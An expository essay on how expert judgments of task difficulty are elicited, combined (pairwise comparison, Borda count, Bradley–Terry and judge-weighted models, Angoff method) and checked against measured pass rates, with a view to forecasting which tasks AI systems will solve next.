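# Expert judgments of task difficulty: how they are elicited, why experts disagree, and how they enter forecasts

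## What a difficulty ordering is and why forecasters ask experts for one

A difficulty ordering is a list of tasks arranged from easiest to hardest for a stated kind of solver. Examiners use such lists to keep one year's paper about as hard as the last. Forecasters of technical progress want them for predicting which tasks AI systems will solve next. Test results show which tasks systems can solve today, but very little about how hard the remaining tasks are, because the best system can score zero both on a task it narrowly fails and on one that will remain unsolved for decades. If systems tend to solve easier tasks before harder ones, an ordering of the unsolved tasks shows the likely sequence in which they will be solved.

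In at least one field, cybersecurity, language models solve problems in roughly the order that people find them difficult. Cybench, a set of 40 problems from security competitions, records each problem's first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team needed. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language model rarely solves a problem with a long first solve time while failing those with shorter ones. In an early test of eight models from 2024, most solved some of the problems with first solve times under 11 minutes, and none solved any with longer times. In a later test of five models with different supporting software, the limit rose to about 32 minutes, with a few successes above it.

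Cybench has a difficulty ordering only because human teams had already been timed solving its problems. Forecasters often care most about tasks for which no such times exist.

### Why ask experts

Most forecasters would rather extrapolate from data where they can. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked a small Delphi panel (a survey in rounds, where participants see a summary of earlier replies before answering again) to rate the importance of forecasting methods on a five-point scale. Extrapolation scored 4.07 and expert elicitation 3.38, while methods that combine statistics with judgment scored highest, at 4.52. Only five or six people rated each of these methods, so the gaps mean little in themselves, but the reasoning behind the preference is sound enough. Extrapolation needs a quantity that has a long enough record and bears on something decision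 makers care about, and few quantities meet both conditions. The panel also rated the question of how to forecast which human tasks machines can take over as above average in importance but only average in feasibility.

A task can lack data for several reasons. It may be new, so nobody has attempted it under controlled conditions. It may be long, so a researcher who wants to time a month's work properly has to pay several skilled people for a month each. Testing may require a laboratory or be dangerous. Some tasks, such as open problems in mathematics, have never been solved, so they have no completion time and no pass rate above zero. An expert can still say which of two such tasks looks harder.

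Murray and colleagues make the same case for estimating the risks of AI, many of which have no precedent, and point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission relies on expert elicitation to estimate the risks of power plants. They expect the dependence on experts to shrink as direct measurements improve. That seems the right attitude, since an expert's guess at the result adds little when a relevant measurement is easy to make.

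### Difficult for whom

A task is hard or easy only relative to a reference solver, which is the person, team or AI system whose success or failure is at issue. The description of the solver has to include the working conditions. When Murray and colleagues asked security specialists to reason about a model that "can solve" a given Cybench problem, the specialists wanted to know whether it solved the problem once or consistently, and in one attempt or several. Each of these conditions describes a different solver, and the experts had not all assumed the same one.

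Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) show how much a difficulty ordering depends on the solver in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*. They gave 100 small puzzles of five types to people and to three AI models. As a stand-in for difficulty, they used response time for people and, for models, the amount of text generated while reasoning, counting correct answers only. Arithmetic puzzles (reach 24 from four given numbers) were on average the hardest type for people and the easiest for every model. Mazes were the hardest type for the models and easier than average for people.

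Within a single type of puzzle, the puzzles that were harder for people were largely also harder for models, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, the correlation turned negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. An ordering made for people may therefore work well for a model within one kind of task but fail badly on a list that mixes kinds. Some of the reversal may come from comparing response time with generated text, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge are not equivalent measures.

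Plain success rates also differ between people and models. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) lists everyday words, such as "data" and "papa", that more than 80% of people found in a word puzzle but models missed more than 92% of the time. In the opposite direction, *The Shared Word* (2026) identifies 43 Dutch word puzzles for which all three human judgments collected were wrong. The model GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of them, and a manual inspection found no single reason why.

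Human difficulty can still be a useful guide to machine difficulty. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compares models with children on six cognitive tasks. Tasks that were harder for children were generally harder for models, and this correspondence was stronger for larger and better models. But even the commercial models matched the children less closely than two random halves of the children matched each other. How well an ordering carries over from people to machines has to be tested, and an expert who judges difficulty for people when the forecast is about machines can be entirely right about people and still mislead the forecaster.

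### Four measures that can disagree

Even with the solver fixed, "harder" can mean several things. Researchers usually measure difficulty by the share of solvers who succeed (the pass rate), the time successful solvers take, the success rate of AI systems, or the date when a person or machine first completed the task.

Suppose a hundred adults, who all know the rules of chess and can read old handwriting, attempt two tasks. One is to transcribe a 60-page parish register without a serious mistake, and the other is to find the winning move in a hard chess problem. The figures below are invented.

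| Measure | Parish register | Chess problem | Harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate among people | 90% | 30% | Chess problem |
| Median time of those who succeed | 8 hours | 10 minutes | Parish register |
| Success rate of a general-purpose AI system | 80% | 40% | Chess problem |
| Year a machine first did it | 2023 | 1995 | Parish register |

These facts are consistent. Transcription is long and dull, but nearly everyone who persists finishes it. People who see the idea in the chess problem solve it quickly, and those who never see it are left out of the timing. The dates reflect effort as well as difficulty, since programmers worked on chess for decades before many of them took an interest in parish registers. Some of Murray's specialists made a similar complaint about first solve times, which may be long because a problem is tedious or because it requires a small piece of specialised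 knowledge.

A forecaster should ask experts about the same measure of difficulty that her question uses. Their answer, given before they see any results, is the task's judged difficulty. Its empirical difficulty is measured from how solvers then perform. Comparing the two tests the expert, but the comparison is fair only if both use the same solver and the same measure.

### Order, spacing and confidence

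An expert can rank tasks correctly by difficulty and still misjudge how long they take. Suppose three tasks take a skilled person 1, 10 and 100 hours. An expert who guesses 1, 2 and 3 hours has the order right but greatly underestimates the gaps between the tasks. Another who guesses 10, 100 and 1,000 hours has both the order and the ratios right, but every estimate is ten times too high.

A correct order is enough to forecast which task AI systems will complete next, but not when they will complete it. Suppose the length of task AI systems can complete (their time horizon) keeps doubling at a steady rate. Going from the 1-hour task to the 100-hour task takes about 6.6 doublings, but going from 1 hour to 3 hours, the expert's compressed guesses, takes only 1.6. A forecaster who used those guesses would expect a wait about a quarter as long as the real one, even though the expert put the tasks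 in the right order.

Research on teachers has separated these errors for decades. Karing, Pfost and Artelt, in *Is Secondary School Teacher Judgment Accuracy Related to the Development of Students’ Reading Literacy?*, list three components of accuracy: rank order, level (whether judgments are too high or too low on average), and differentiation (whether judgments are as spread out as the real values). They warn that a single overall score mixes up different biases. The 40 teachers in their study correctly predicted 66% of individual passes and failures on a reading test, but their ranking of pupils within a class correlated only 0.19 with the pupils' actual scores. Lohmann, Machts and colleagues (2025), in *A more comprehensive, more reliable multilevel approach*, propose a statistical model that handles all three components together.

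Studies usually find that experts judge which tasks are harder more accurately than how hard each task is. *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining* cites earlier research in which judges predicted the relative difficulty of exam questions well and the absolute level poorly. This is one reason to ask experts only which of two tasks is harder and let a statistical scaling model estimate the spacing. But an expert's accuracy may vary from one set of tasks to another. In *Zuverlässigkeit von diagnostischen Lehrerurteilen* (on the reliability of teachers' diagnostic judgments), Lintorf, McElvany and colleagues had 96 teachers judge two sets of six tasks and compared the judgments with the performance of 1,031 students. The teachers' accuracy was not comparable across the two sets on any of the three components. Six tasks are very few, and a forecaster who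 vets experts on a handful of examples should expect the same instability.

Calibration is the match between what an expert states and what happens, and it means something slightly different for each kind of error.

For order, the unit is the pair. Collect every pair of tasks about which the expert said "80% sure that this one is harder". If she is calibrated, 80% of those pairs come out as she said. With sixty such pairs that means 48; if only 36 do, her "80%" has been worth 60%, and the forecaster can read it that way in future. (Sixty pairs are less evidence than they sound. Ten tasks make 45 pairs, and one badly misplaced task can spoil nine of them.)

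For the spacing to be right, the expert's estimates themselves have to match the measured values. Tasks that she puts at ten hours should take about ten hours on average, and tasks that she calls four times as long should take about four times as long. If forecasters include some tasks of known difficulty and find that her estimates are consistently ten times too high, they can divide by ten, but they can't fix a scrambled order this way.

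Forecasters need to check experts' confidence separately from their accuracy, because two experts can order tasks equally well but differ in how well they judge their own accuracy. If both get 70% of pairs right, and one claims 70% confidence on average while the other claims 95%, the forecaster can use the first expert's probabilities as they stand but has to discount the second's. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) define overconfidence as mean confidence above the percentage of correct answers. They also discuss the hard–easy effect, the finding that overconfidence is greater on harder questions. If that holds for judgments of difficulty, experts will be most overconfident about pairs of tasks that are close in difficulty, which are the hardest to order. Forecasters can check ranges in the same way, since an expert's 80% ranges for working time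 should contain the measured time in 80% of cases.

*Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic* applies these scores to comparisons between pairs of objects, and finds that the results change with the size of the pool the objects come from. An expert's overconfidence therefore depends partly on which comparisons she is given. Good calibration also doesn't require knowledge. Someone who answers "50%" to every pair, with the order of the tasks shuffled within each pair, is perfectly calibrated but gives the forecaster no information about which task is harder.

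### Why agreement is weak evidence

A forecaster who has no results to check her experts against can compare their judgments with each other, but this only reveals errors they don't share. For example, one expert might misread a task, while another might have struggled with something like it last week. Random errors like these vary between experts, so they show up as disagreement and shrink when the forecaster averages over more people. Averaging doesn't reduce errors common to the whole group, which occur because its members learned from the same books or imagine the same solver. Since shared errors don't cause disagreement, the forecaster may take the group's agreement as a sign that it is right.

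*Teachers’ and Researchers’ Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning* (Nathan and Koedinger, 2000) may be the clearest example. Nathan and Koedinger asked 67 mathematics teachers to rank twelve problems by how hard their students would find them, and 35 education researchers to rank six. The problems came in six types based on the same calculations. In one, a waiter earns an unknown hourly wage for 6 hours, adds $66 in tips and ends up with $81.90, and the student has to find the wage. The same problem also appeared as a sentence about numbers with no story, and as the equation x · 6 + 66 = 81.90. Each of these three forms had an arithmetic version, in which the unknown was the result of the calculation.

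Most teachers correctly expected algebra to be harder than arithmetic, but most also wrongly expected the worded algebra problems to be harder than the equation. In two groups, of 76 and 171 students, the algebra equation was the hardest problem type, with 37% and 29% correct, compared with 59% and 60% for the waiter story. Many students worked backwards from the story's total without writing an equation. Such informal methods succeeded about 70% of the time on the algebra problems, while formal symbol manipulation succeeded about half the time.

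Nathan and Koedinger report a rank correlation (Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1) of 0.61 between the teachers' ratings and the students' performance, and conclude that teachers predicted much of what makes problems hard. But the teachers' average order matches the first group's scores on only eight of the fifteen possible pairs of problem types, so the published figure presumably treats ties or near-ties differently from this plain count. The errors are systematic, since in six of the seven wrong pairs the teachers ranked an equation as easier than a worded problem on which students did better.

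The teachers' order matched the sequence of topics in their textbooks far better, with a tau of 0.867, which means the two orders agreed on fourteen of fifteen pairs. Nathan and Koedinger suggest that teachers absorb the sequence from the books, or that teachers and textbook authors start from the same view of how mathematics develops. Koedinger and Nathan (2004) later noted that most of the 35 researchers also predicted that algebra students would find story problems harder than the matching equations. The researchers' predictions therefore did not provide an independent check. Surveying ten times as many teachers from the same schools would have produced much the same wrong order, with a smaller margin of error. Eight of the 67 teachers consistently and correctly ranked equations as harder than worded problems, but an average over the whole group hides their answers.

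Experts can also agree because they have talked to each other. Murray and colleagues split their specialists into two discussion groups with identical materials, and each group converged on its own reasoning and range of estimates. Someone who observed only one group would have been too confident in its answer.

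## Ways of asking experts, and how their answers become one ordering

Suppose a forecaster asks three judges to rank four tasks from easiest to hardest. Judge 1 answers ABCD, judge 2 answers ACBD and judge 3 answers BADC. All three think that A is easier than C and D, and that B is easier than D. They split two to one on the other three pairs. The forecaster needs a rule to combine their answers into a single ordering, and the rules she can use depend on how she asked the question.

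### Six ways to put the question

Asking for a number, such as a rating from 1 to 10, is the least work. Each judge gives one answer per task, so 40 tasks take 40 answers. The trouble is that judges use the numbers differently, which is why Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, warn that direct ratings may be unreliable. Suppose judges 1 and 2 keep to the middle of the scale while judge 3 uses all of it:

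| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Judge 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Judge 3 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Average | 3.7 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 6.0 |

The averages give the order BADC, which is the same as judge 3's. The other two judges both think A is easier than B and C is easier than D, but judge 3's ratings are spaced widely enough to outweigh theirs. Converting each judge's ratings to ranks fixes this, but it discards whatever the judges knew about how far apart the tasks are in difficulty.

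Judges can instead estimate how long each task would take a specified solver. This also needs only one answer per task, and the forecaster can later check the estimates by timing solvers. But a single huge guess can dominate the mean. If the judges give task D 4, 8 and 100 hours, the mean is 37 hours, the median is 8, and the geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is about 15. The question also has to specify how to count solvers who never finish, like those who miss the idea in the chess problem.

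A third format is sorting tasks into bins, such as "under a day" and "a day or more". It takes one quick decision per task, but it hides the order within each bin, and chance can decide which bin a task near the boundary lands in. With two bins of two tasks each, judges 1 and 3 would both call A and B easy and C and D hard, even though they disagree about the order inside both bins. Judge 2 would call A and C easy and B and D hard. The number of judges who call each task hard is then 0 for A, 1 for B, 2 for C and 3 for D. These counts give a full order, but only because judge 2 disagreed with the others.

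In a full ranking, the format of the example, the judge orders all the tasks in one list. A judge who can't separate B from C has to invent an order for them, and the forecaster can't tell an invented order from a confident one. Four tasks are easy to rank, but sorting 40 can take about 160 comparisons, even with an efficient method. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, suggest that ranking may suit sets of five or fewer.

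A judge can also build a ranking by repeatedly picking the easiest task left. Judge 2 would pick A from all four, then C from the remaining three, then B, leaving D. Ranking n tasks this way takes only n − 1 picks, but the judge has to look over every remaining task before each pick, which adds up to 819 looks for 40 tasks. The judge also can't correct an early mistake, because a picked task never comes up again. The format works best when the forecaster cares mostly about one end of the ranking, such as which few tasks will be solved next, because she can stop after a few picks. If she cares about the hardest tasks, she can ask for the hardest one left instead.

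In pairwise comparison, or comparative judgement, experts say which of two tasks is harder. Each question is simple, but n tasks make n(n−1)/2 pairs: 6 for 4 tasks, 780 for 40 and 4,950 for 100. *Scale Separation Reliability* notes that the work is monotonous and that assessment researchers have long considered the method inefficient. It was also once awkward to organise. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes six people around a table, each comparing 40 pairs from a set of 20 student portfolios. Their combined order correlated 0.89 with one known from earlier work, but they kept having to wait for each other's papers. Software has since removed the waiting, but the work is still monotonous.

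### Thurstone's argument

The usual defence of this extra work goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who published his law of comparative judgment in 1927. As Jones and Davies summarise the idea, people are consistent when they compare things but inconsistent when they judge in absolute terms. For example, they give varying estimates of an object's weight but agree on which of two objects is heavier.

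Part of the reason is that comparing two tasks cancels out the judge's severity. If a judge's rating of a task is the task's difficulty, plus a constant for how severe the judge is, plus random error, then the constant drops out when one rating is subtracted from the other. Kimbell quotes the assessment researcher Alastair Pollitt making this point about strict and lenient examiners. But severity cancels only if it applies equally to both tasks. The mathematics teachers who underrated equations and overrated worded problems would make the same mistake in a direct comparison.

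Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, also showed how to get distances out of comparisons. He assumed that an object makes a slightly different impression each time someone judges it, and that these impressions form a bell curve around a typical value. If two tasks lie close together, their curves overlap and the easier one will sometimes seem harder. If they lie far apart, that almost never happens. The proportion of judgments that go each way therefore reveals the distance. In symbols,

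S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two tasks, σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of the impressions they make, and r is the correlation between those impressions. x₁₂ is the point on a standard bell curve that matches the proportion of judgments putting task 1 above task 2. If the spreads are equal and the impressions are uncorrelated, the distance between the tasks is 1.41 · x₁₂, measured in spreads. In the example, two of the three judges call B harder than A, so x is 0.43 and B is about 0.6 spreads above A.

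Three judges are far too few for such a calculation. Thurstone, in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, describes the ideal as one observer judging each pair several hundred times. That is possible with weights, but an expert who has compared two programming tasks once will remember the answer. Researchers therefore collect one answer from each of many judges and treat the differences between people as if they were fluctuations in one person's answers. Thurstone thought this safe unless the group is "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features. Specialists judging difficulty may well be split this way, since each finds her own field easier.

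### Combining rankings: the Borda count and Kendall's W

With full rankings, the simplest rule is to add up the ranks. The judges rank task A first, first and second, for a sum of 4. The sums for B, C and D are 6, 9 and 11, so the combined order is ABCD. This is equivalent to the Borda count, in which a task gets one point for every task that a judge ranks below it. Counting a point for each easier task instead gives A, B, C and D totals of 1, 3, 6 and 8, which are also the number of times a judge called each task the harder of a pair.

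The Borda count treats each step in a ranking as equally large, so the order of two tasks can depend on which other tasks are on the list, even if no judge changes her mind about the two. Suppose the forecaster adds three tasks, which judges 1 and 2 put at the hard end and judge 3 puts between B and A. A's rank sum rises to 7 while B's stays at 6. B now ranks as easier, although two of the three judges still think A is easier.

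Kendall's W measures how closely the rankings agree. With m judges and n tasks,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where S adds up the squared distances of the rank sums from their average. Here the average is 7.5, the distances are −3.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 3.5, and S is 29. Three identical rankings would have given 45. W is therefore 12 × 29 / (9 × 60), or 0.64.

A W of 0.64 is weak evidence that the three judges agree. Three judges ranking at random would produce a W of 0.33 on average, and 0.64 or more about 15% of the time. The rank correlation between the lists of Judges 2 and 3 is zero, while Judge 1's list has correlations of 0.8 and 0.6 with theirs. A forecaster who reports W should also report these pairwise correlations, because the same W can result from mild disagreement among all the judges or a sharp split between two camps.

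### The Bradley–Terry model

Ranks can't be added up when judges have compared only some of the pairs. The standard tool for this is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each task a score s and sets the chance that a judge calls B harder than A at

P(B harder than A) = e^(s_B − s_A) / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

The chance depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 2.718 / 3.718, or 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

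To fit the model, a computer adjusts the scores until each task's expected number of "harder" verdicts matches the number it received. In the example, this gives −1.89 for A, −0.76 for B, 0.76 for C and 1.89 for D. At those scores, D has a 98% chance of a "harder" verdict against A, 93% against B and 75% against C. With three judges, D's expected number of "harder" verdicts is 3 × (0.98 + 0.93 + 0.75), or about 8, which matches the 8 it received.

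The order is the same as the Borda order, as it always is when judges compare every pair equally often. The model also uses indirect evidence. Only two of the three judges called C harder than B, but the fitted chance that a judge would do so is 82%, because the unanimous verdicts on other pairs lower B's score and raise C's. Jones and Davies's formula for the standard error of a score gives 0.9 to 1.1 for these tasks, about as large as most gaps between neighbouring scores. These errors may be too small, because the formula assumes 18 independent answers and the judges gave only three rankings.

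The gaps between scores measure how reliably the judges tell tasks apart, not how much harder one task is than another. Suppose one task takes 60 minutes and another takes 70, and every judge can see that the second includes all the steps of the first plus one more. They will all call the second task harder, and the model will place the two very far apart. When the answers are unanimous, the best-fitting gap is infinite, and software has to add a correction to keep it finite. A 1-hour task and a 100-hour task will get the same score if their descriptions look equally hard.

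The gap also depends on who is judging. If 73% of generalists and 95% of specialists call one task harder than another, the gap is 1 for the generalists and about 3 for the specialists, even though the difference in solving time or failure rate is the same. To convert the scale into hours, a forecaster needs measured times for at least a few of the tasks and has to check that the conversion holds along the whole scale.

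### When the answers go round in circles

Pairwise answers can contradict each other in a way that rankings can't. A judge may call B harder than A, C harder than B, and then A harder than C. She may have been careless, or she may have changed her standard between questions. She might compare A with B by length, B with C by the specialised knowledge they need, and C with A by how many people would fail.

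A useful check is the share of all triples of tasks on which a judge's answers are circular. Someone who answers at random will be circular on a quarter of them. An expert whose share is close to that is contributing almost no information, or understands the question differently from one pair to the next.

Circles can also arise between judges who are each perfectly consistent. If three judges rank three tasks from easiest to hardest as ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority calls B harder than A, C harder than B, and A harder than C. Both the Borda count and the Bradley–Terry model then give all three tasks the same score. The tie is a reasonable summary of the votes, but a forecaster who sees only the scores might wrongly conclude that the judges found the tasks equally hard.

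### How many comparisons, and which ones

Ordering 40 tasks doesn't require all 780 possible comparisons, but the comparisons collected must link every task to every other through some chain. If judges compare only A with B and C with D, there is no way to place the first pair relative to the second. Jones and Davies cite a common guideline of ten times as many comparisons as items, with suggestions ranging from 5 to 17 times. Kinnear and colleagues analysed 101 sets of comparisons and concluded that ten per item are generally enough.

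These guidelines are easy to misread because every comparison involves two items. With 400 comparisons of 40 tasks, there are ten comparisons per task, but each task appears in twenty. Based on simulations, Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma recommend in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* that each item appear in 41. For 40 tasks that makes 820 comparisons, more than the 780 possible pairs. The right number depends on how much precision the forecaster needs and how far apart the tasks are in difficulty.

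Adaptive designs try to reduce the work by using earlier answers to choose each pair. Comparing a very easy task with a very hard one adds little information because the result is predictable, so the software pairs tasks whose current scores are close. Kimbell reports a trial of this method in which 28 judges compared fewer than 6% of the possible pairs among about 350 portfolios. The scores had a spread of almost 3 units and a typical error of 0.67. The reported reliability, the share of the variance in scores that isn't due to error, was 0.95.

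Tom Bramley, of the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, then showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can inflate this figure. This probably happens because some items win their first comparisons by luck, and the software then pairs them mostly with other winners. It rarely compares them with the items they might really belong with, so a gap that arose by chance remains. Such gaps stretch the scale, which makes the error look small relative to the spread.

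The same thing happened with real judges. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, found a reported reliability of 0.97 for an adaptive study of English essays, but only 0.82 when judges compared a subset of the essays in every possible pairing. A non-adaptive study had a reliability of 0.70, yet its scores correlated slightly better with examiners' marks. Kimbell describes another set of essays with a reported reliability of 0.95, for which two separate teams of judges produced orders that correlated only 0.64. The order itself may also be worse, according to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024).

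Kimbell, who worked on the project that developed the adaptive method, says the two sides have largely settled the technical question. The software company now keeps a minimum gap between paired items, and Bramley agreed that the inflation should disappear with a gap of 1.5 units and at least 15 rounds of judging. Bramley still asked whether adaptive pairing is worth the trouble. For difficulty orderings it probably isn't, because lists of tasks are usually short enough for random pairing, which Jones and Davies recommend. A forecaster can then split her judges into two groups, fit the model to each, and see whether the orders match, though a match doesn't show that the order fits real pass rates.

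### Giving some judges more weight

The ordinary Bradley–Terry model treats all judges as equally good. The traditional remedy is a misfit statistic, which measures how often a judge's answers contradict the fitted scores' predictions. Researchers can then remove the judges with the worst misfit and fit the model again. This removes careless judges, but it would also have removed the few teachers in Nathan and Koedinger's study who ranked the equations correctly.

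Several papers from 2026 estimate each judge's reliability along with the scores. All were written for language models that judge the output of other language models, but the mathematics is the same for human experts. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, multiply the gap between two scores by a number γ for each judge:

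P(judge k calls B harder than A) = e^(γₖ(s_B − s_A)) / (1 + e^(γₖ(s_B − s_A)))

For a gap of 1, a judge with γ = 2 calls B harder 88% of the time. A judge with γ = 0.1 does so 52% of the time, barely above chance, so her answers have little effect on the scores.

The weighting seems to help when judges differ a lot. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the ordinary model's scores were biased, and more data narrowed its error ranges around the wrong values. On real comparisons of chatbots, weighting raised the correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 0.970 to 0.996. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a nearly identical model in *Who can we trust?* and report a smaller gain, from 0.494 to 0.505, in correlation with human scores on a set of news summaries. Each judge in their study compared every possible pair, which a panel of busy experts will rarely do.

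This can go badly with little data, as the running example shows. Judge 1 agrees with the combined order on all six pairs, judge 2 on five and judge 3 on four. As long as the scores keep that order, the fit keeps improving however large γ for judge 1 becomes. The forecaster would then rely almost entirely on judge 1, only because her ordering happened to fall between the other two. If C later turned out to be the hardest task, judge 3 would have been the only one to rank it correctly.

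Even with plenty of data, γ measures how closely a judge follows the common scale, and Xu and colleagues caution against reading it as correctness. In Qian and colleagues' study, the estimated reliabilities correlated 0.72 with how well the judges matched human scores, but 0.90 with how rarely they gave circular answers. A judge who follows a simple but wrong rule, such as "the longer description is the harder task", never gives a circular answer. If several judges follow it, the model can rate them as reliable because they are consistent.

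*Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets judges differ in their preferences as well as their reliability. In one example, a programming expert prefers a terse but correct answer to a polished one with a fatal bug, while two generalists prefer the polished one. The pooled judgments favour the correct answer only 31% of the time, and collecting more comparisons makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. A single reliability number per judge doesn't help, because all three follow the consensus equally closely apart from this one split. The paper's model reports the consensus and the expert's departure from it separately, so a forecaster can see that the judges disagree, but not which side is right.

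All of these methods estimate judges' reliability from differences between their answers, so they miss shared errors, as plain averaging does. If task D has a shortcut that none of the three judges has heard of, they can all overrate its difficulty without affecting their reliability estimates. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that even when judges disagree, their method can't distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority without outside results. To find such errors, a forecaster needs tasks whose difficulty someone has already measured.

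## Exam questions: experts' judgments compared with pass rates

Exam boards measure the difficulty of thousands of questions every year. Experts can judge the questions before the exam, and thousands of candidates then answer them under the same conditions. Experts and candidates see the same wording, and a marking scheme defines success. Few other fields allow such a well-controlled test of expert judgment. The usual measure of empirical difficulty is facility, the average score on a question as a percentage of the marks available, so a higher facility means an easier question.

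Pass rates on exam questions are stable enough to check experts' judgments against. England's Standards and Testing Agency tries out questions for its primary school tests on about a thousand pupils before using them. For the 2017 mathematics test, the questions' difficulties in the trial correlated 0.976 with their difficulties in the real test. Noise in the results is therefore rarely the reason that experts' judgments match them poorly.

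Trials cost money, though, and pupils may leak the questions. Exam boards therefore want to know how far they can rely on experts alone.

### The Angoff method

The most widely used way of collecting these judgments takes its name from William Angoff, who described it in 1971. Its purpose is to set a pass mark, and it usually goes like this:

1. The organisers assemble a panel of subject experts and describe the borderline candidate, someone who would pass on a good day and fail on a bad one.
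2. Each judge estimates, for every question, what percentage of borderline candidates would answer it correctly.
3. The organisers add up each judge's percentages, which gives the score that the judge expects a borderline candidate to get.
4. They average these scores over the panel, and the result is the recommended pass mark.
5. In many versions the judges then discuss the questions, look at how real candidates did, and revise their estimates.

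A judge who puts a borderline candidate's chances of answering five questions correctly at 90%, 80%, 60%, 50% and 40% expects that candidate to score 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 3.2 marks out of 5. Angoff's main proposal was for judges to decide only whether a borderline candidate would get each question right. He put the version with percentages, which nearly everyone now uses, in a footnote.

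A judge using this method has to imagine the borderline candidate and then estimate how that candidate would actually perform, as Impara and Plake (1998) point out in *TEACHERS ABILITY TO ESTIMATE ITEM DIFFICULTY*. To test both skills in judges who knew the candidates, they asked 26 sixth-grade teachers to estimate how their own pupils, 724 in total, would do on a 50-question science test used across the school district. The teachers were more accurate about their pupils as a whole than about the borderline group, but they were not highly accurate about either.

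In *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*, eight judges estimated probabilities for the questions on two 90-question tests, which 358 students took. The average error was 14 percentage points on both tests, and the best judge on the first test was off by 12 points. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, ten medical school teachers' estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the observed difficulty of the questions.

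Some of the error is systematic. Bramley (2020), in *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests*, cites evidence from the 1950s and the 2010s that judges think easy questions are harder than they are, and hard questions easier. Their estimates are therefore too close together, and an exam board can correct this by spreading them out if it knows the point at which judges are unbiased. One proposal assumes that this point is 50%, which Bramley finds plausible but wants tested.

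### Does comparing questions work better?

If judges mainly misjudge how hard questions are overall and how far apart they are in difficulty, asking them only to rank the questions should help. Attali, Saldivia and colleagues (2014) make this argument in *Estimating Item Difficulty With Comparative Judgments*. They note that experts have mostly done poorly at estimating difficulty, and that earlier studies had judges rate each question independently. They instead had judges rank mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test, in packs of seven. Across 825 packs, each ranked by one judge, the median correlation between the judge's ranking and the questions' facilities (the share of test-takers who answered correctly) was about 0.79. They conclude that judges are reasonably successful at ranking questions by difficulty, and that their success varies little with their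 background.

In the early 1950s, Lorge and Kruglov had judges rank arithmetic questions from high school admission tests by difficulty. *Estimating Item Difficulty with Large Language Models as Experts* (Kolesnikova, Fedyanin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pooled rankings correlated 0.83 to 0.84 with real difficulty, but the judges' estimates of pass rates were significantly off. Pooling seems to have mattered, because single judges' rankings in the same line of research had correlations from 0.52 to 0.84.

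Neither result shows that the comparison itself caused the difference. In that research, the pooled estimates of pass rates correlated 0.80 to 0.87 with the real rates, as well as the rankings did. Kolesnikova and colleagues reviewed the literature and found no study that ran the two procedures independently and scored them on the same measure. They also found correlations from about zero to 0.9 across studies of expert judgment, a range too wide for a forecaster to rely on any single figure.

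Tom Benton, a colleague of Bramley's at Cambridge Assessment, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in 2020. He used judgments from *A Comparison of Expected Difficulty, Actual Difficulty and Assessment of Problem Solving* (2015), a study by Ofqual, England's exams regulator. Judges had compared pairs of mathematics questions, and a Bradley–Terry model had turned their judgments into a score for each question. Benton matched these scores with results on six papers from the GCSE, which pupils in England take at about 16. Each paper had more than 5,000 candidates. Foundation papers are for weaker candidates and Higher papers for stronger ones.

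| Paper | Questions | Spread of facilities (SD) | Correlation with judged difficulty | Typical error when predicting from judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 Foundation | 30 | 28.2 | −0.57 | 23.6 |
| Unit 1 Higher | 27 | 19.8 | −0.44 | 18.1 |
| Unit 2 Foundation | 28 | 21.1 | −0.50 | 18.6 |
| Unit 2 Higher | 22 | 20.9 | −0.26 | 20.6 |
| Unit 3 Foundation | 39 | 23.6 | −0.57 | 19.7 |
| Unit 3 Higher | 35 | 22.2 | −0.48 | 19.8 |

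The correlations are negative because candidates score lower on harder questions, so only their size matters. If judged and real difficulty both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.57 means that judges put about 69% of pairs of questions in the right order, compared with 50% by guessing. A correlation of 0.26 means about 58%, and Attali and colleagues' 0.79 would mean 79%.

Benton then asked how many students' results would predict the questions' facilities as well as the judges' scores did. He drew one student at random, used that student's score on each question as an estimate of its facility, and correlated these estimates with the real facilities. He repeated this with samples of up to ten students. On most exam papers, the judges' scores correlated with the real facilities about as well as a single student's scores did on average, and the results of five students were almost certain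 to correlate better.

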